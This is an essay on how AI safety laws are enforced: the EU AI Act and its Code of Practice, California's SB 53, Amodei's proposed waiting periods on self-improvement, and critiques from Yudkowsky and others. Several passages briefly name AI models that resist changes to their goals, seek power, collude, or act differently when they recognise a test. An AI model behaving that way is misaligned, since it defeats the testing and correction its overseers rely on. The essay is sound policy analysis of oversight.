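The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer that fails to do this and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

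These fines are large enough to matter to a leading company. If Anthropic's turnover were $65 billion, a 3% fine would be $1.95 billion, nearly 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. But a company that breaks the rules may not be caught, so if breaking them would save it $750 million, a $1.95 billion fine will deter it only if it thinks the chance of paying is above about 38%.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but the Act applies to developers whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Code asks for independent outside evaluation in many cases. It also asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model within five days, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face wouldn't be exempt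 merely because nobody was injured.

The Code is unusual in directly addressing a model's tendencies. It names loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also tells signatories to consider whether a model tends to resist changes to its goals, seek power, or collude with other models. It doesn't prescribe how to build a model without these tendencies, so developers can change their methods as they learn more.

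This approach works well in theory, but compliance is hard for the Commission to check. Each developer proposes its own standard for acceptable risk, so the Commission's staff must know enough to tell when a standard is too lax or the evidence too weak. There is little record of how well they do this, because the Commission couldn't fine these developers until August 2026.

The Act may also miss the models that matter most for self-improvement, because it mainly concerns models that a company places on the European market. A developer could use its best model only for internal research in California for a few months, then sell Europeans the successor that model helped to build. The Code helps by asking signatories to consider risks throughout a model's life, but SB 53 addresses internal use more plainly.

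### Speed limits and the power to stop

Amodei's essay of 30 November deals with internal use from the start and lists five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The last would stop companies from training or deploying more capable systems until they met matching safety standards. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei describing the proposed 60-to-90-day waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

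To check a waiting period, a court would need only two dates, but the first, when training ended, may be unclear. If a company updates a model's weights every week, it may never finish training in the legal sense. A better rule might start the waiting period whenever a version first passes a set of capability tests, and require the company to log every use of that version in research.

Critics of Amodei's plan mostly doubt that it would work. Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, who thinks the proposed waits are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. It also reports that two of Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, share his doubts about judging models case by case. They fear companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

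This is Yudkowsky's objection about modular code again. It is strong against any rule that approves a model once it passes its tests, but weaker against a waiting period, which delays every model regardless of its results or the quality of the tests.

The US government already has the power to stop models in some form. ARI reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking frontier releases on unspecified criteria. Blocking them may well have prevented harm, but a developer can't try to meet a standard it doesn't know, and a court can't easily tell whether officials applied it fairly. Unwritten criteria also allow a government to favour companies it likes. Amodei's plan would at least require Congress to put its criteria in writing.

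A safety law passed by Congress could conflict with the Constitution. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that American courts would treat the classification of AI research as a classic prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is made public, which courts rarely allow. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If they are right, a rule about what a company may do with its weights, such as a waiting period, should be more likely to survive a court challenge than a ban on publishing a training method.

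Mark and Scher also insist that an agency's authority must come from Congress, which complicates the test about theory. Letting an agency revise the details is the obvious way to avoid fixing a mistaken idea in law, but the more freedom a statute gives the agency, the easier it may be for a company to argue that Congress never authorised a particular order.

Some people doubt that Anthropic wants such a law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group on law and AI, says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would override some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. "Imminent" is a poor word here because a fault that a model passes to its successor may do nothing for two generations and then be impossible to correct. Bullock suggests that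 Anthropic could easily prove him wrong if somebody drafted the bill Amodei describes and the company said publicly whether it supported it.

A binding rule should shift less development to competitors within the United States than one company's restraint does. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that a day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model. A federal waiting period would also cover Google, but not a developer in China.

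Governments have made a small start on that problem. The President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026 with 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada and Singapore. It calls for mandatory testing before deployment and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

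The call doesn't limit self-improvement or give anyone the power to stop a project. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it isn't binding and doesn't say what the thresholds would be. For now, it sets no requirement that a developer could break, so it can't be enforced. The American and Chinese leaders, whose countries are home to most of the leading developers, were not among the first signatories.

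### Whether these laws reach an AI's goals

Hibbard's critique quotes Yudkowsky's 2001 prediction that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky expected a frightened public to demand something like a ban on disobedient machines. Such a ban would have been a bad law, because a machine that obeys everyone will obey a criminal. Developers now train their models to refuse some orders.

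The forecast was wrong about existing laws, which require developers to publish, test, report and refrain from lying. None of them simply orders a machine to obey. The closest thing to the law he feared is the bill from Sanders and Casar. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. A court would have to decide when a system had surpassed us, which would be difficult because AI is already better than people at some things and worse at others. The bill hasn't passed, and it too would apply to the people who build the machines.

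So lawmakers avoided the mistake Yudkowsky predicted, but largely by not regulating the goal system. A company could comply with SB 53 and still release a model with bad goals, as long as it published a framework, followed it and made no false statements. The European Code comes closer to regulating goals because it requires signatories to look for bad dispositions, but neither it nor SB 53 can make a developer find what its tests can't detect.

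Medicine shows that this needn't make regulation impossible. The law requires drug companies to run trials, which usually reveal whether a drug is poisonous, without specifying which molecule to make. A law that requires evidence can only be as good as the evidence available, and tests of a model's goals are much less reliable than drug trials because a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Better tests would strengthen existing laws without amendment.

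Yudkowsky's objection is therefore partly right about today's laws, but it doesn't support his own alternative. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006), Hibbard asked whether the Institute intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react and, if not, how its safe design would be enforced except by government. Informal pressure can't be enough, since a developer that ignores its critics can also ignore a good theory of goals.

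### What a record of enforcement would have to show

Most of these laws are too new for anyone to know how well they work, and no court is publicly known to have ruled on what SB 53 requires. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents reported to it, without naming the companies, which should provide some useful evidence. We know of several serious incidents in 2026. If the summary shows almost none, either the law's definition of an incident is too narrow or companies aren't reporting, and the attorney general could find out which.

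The investigations of the Hugging Face attack could provide a second kind of evidence. If a state proves that OpenAI broke a specific promise in its framework, that will show that such promises can be enforced. The case could also fail because the promise was too vague, and legislators would then know which wording to make more specific.

To learn whether audits lower the risk, a government could repeat Anthropic's experiment on a larger scale, giving auditors a mixture of sound models and models with planted faults. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious fault in its goals. If auditors find 90% of such faults and never raise a false alarm, a clean report reduces the chance to about 2%. If they find only 30%, a clean report reduces it only to about 15%. The remaining risk would probably be higher with accidental faults than with planted ones.

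If researchers and computing power moved from regulated developers to unregulated ones soon after a law took effect, that would give some support to Yudkowsky's fear of displacement. If they stayed, and regulators had made a company delay or change a model it wanted to use, that would be the best answer yet to his challenge.
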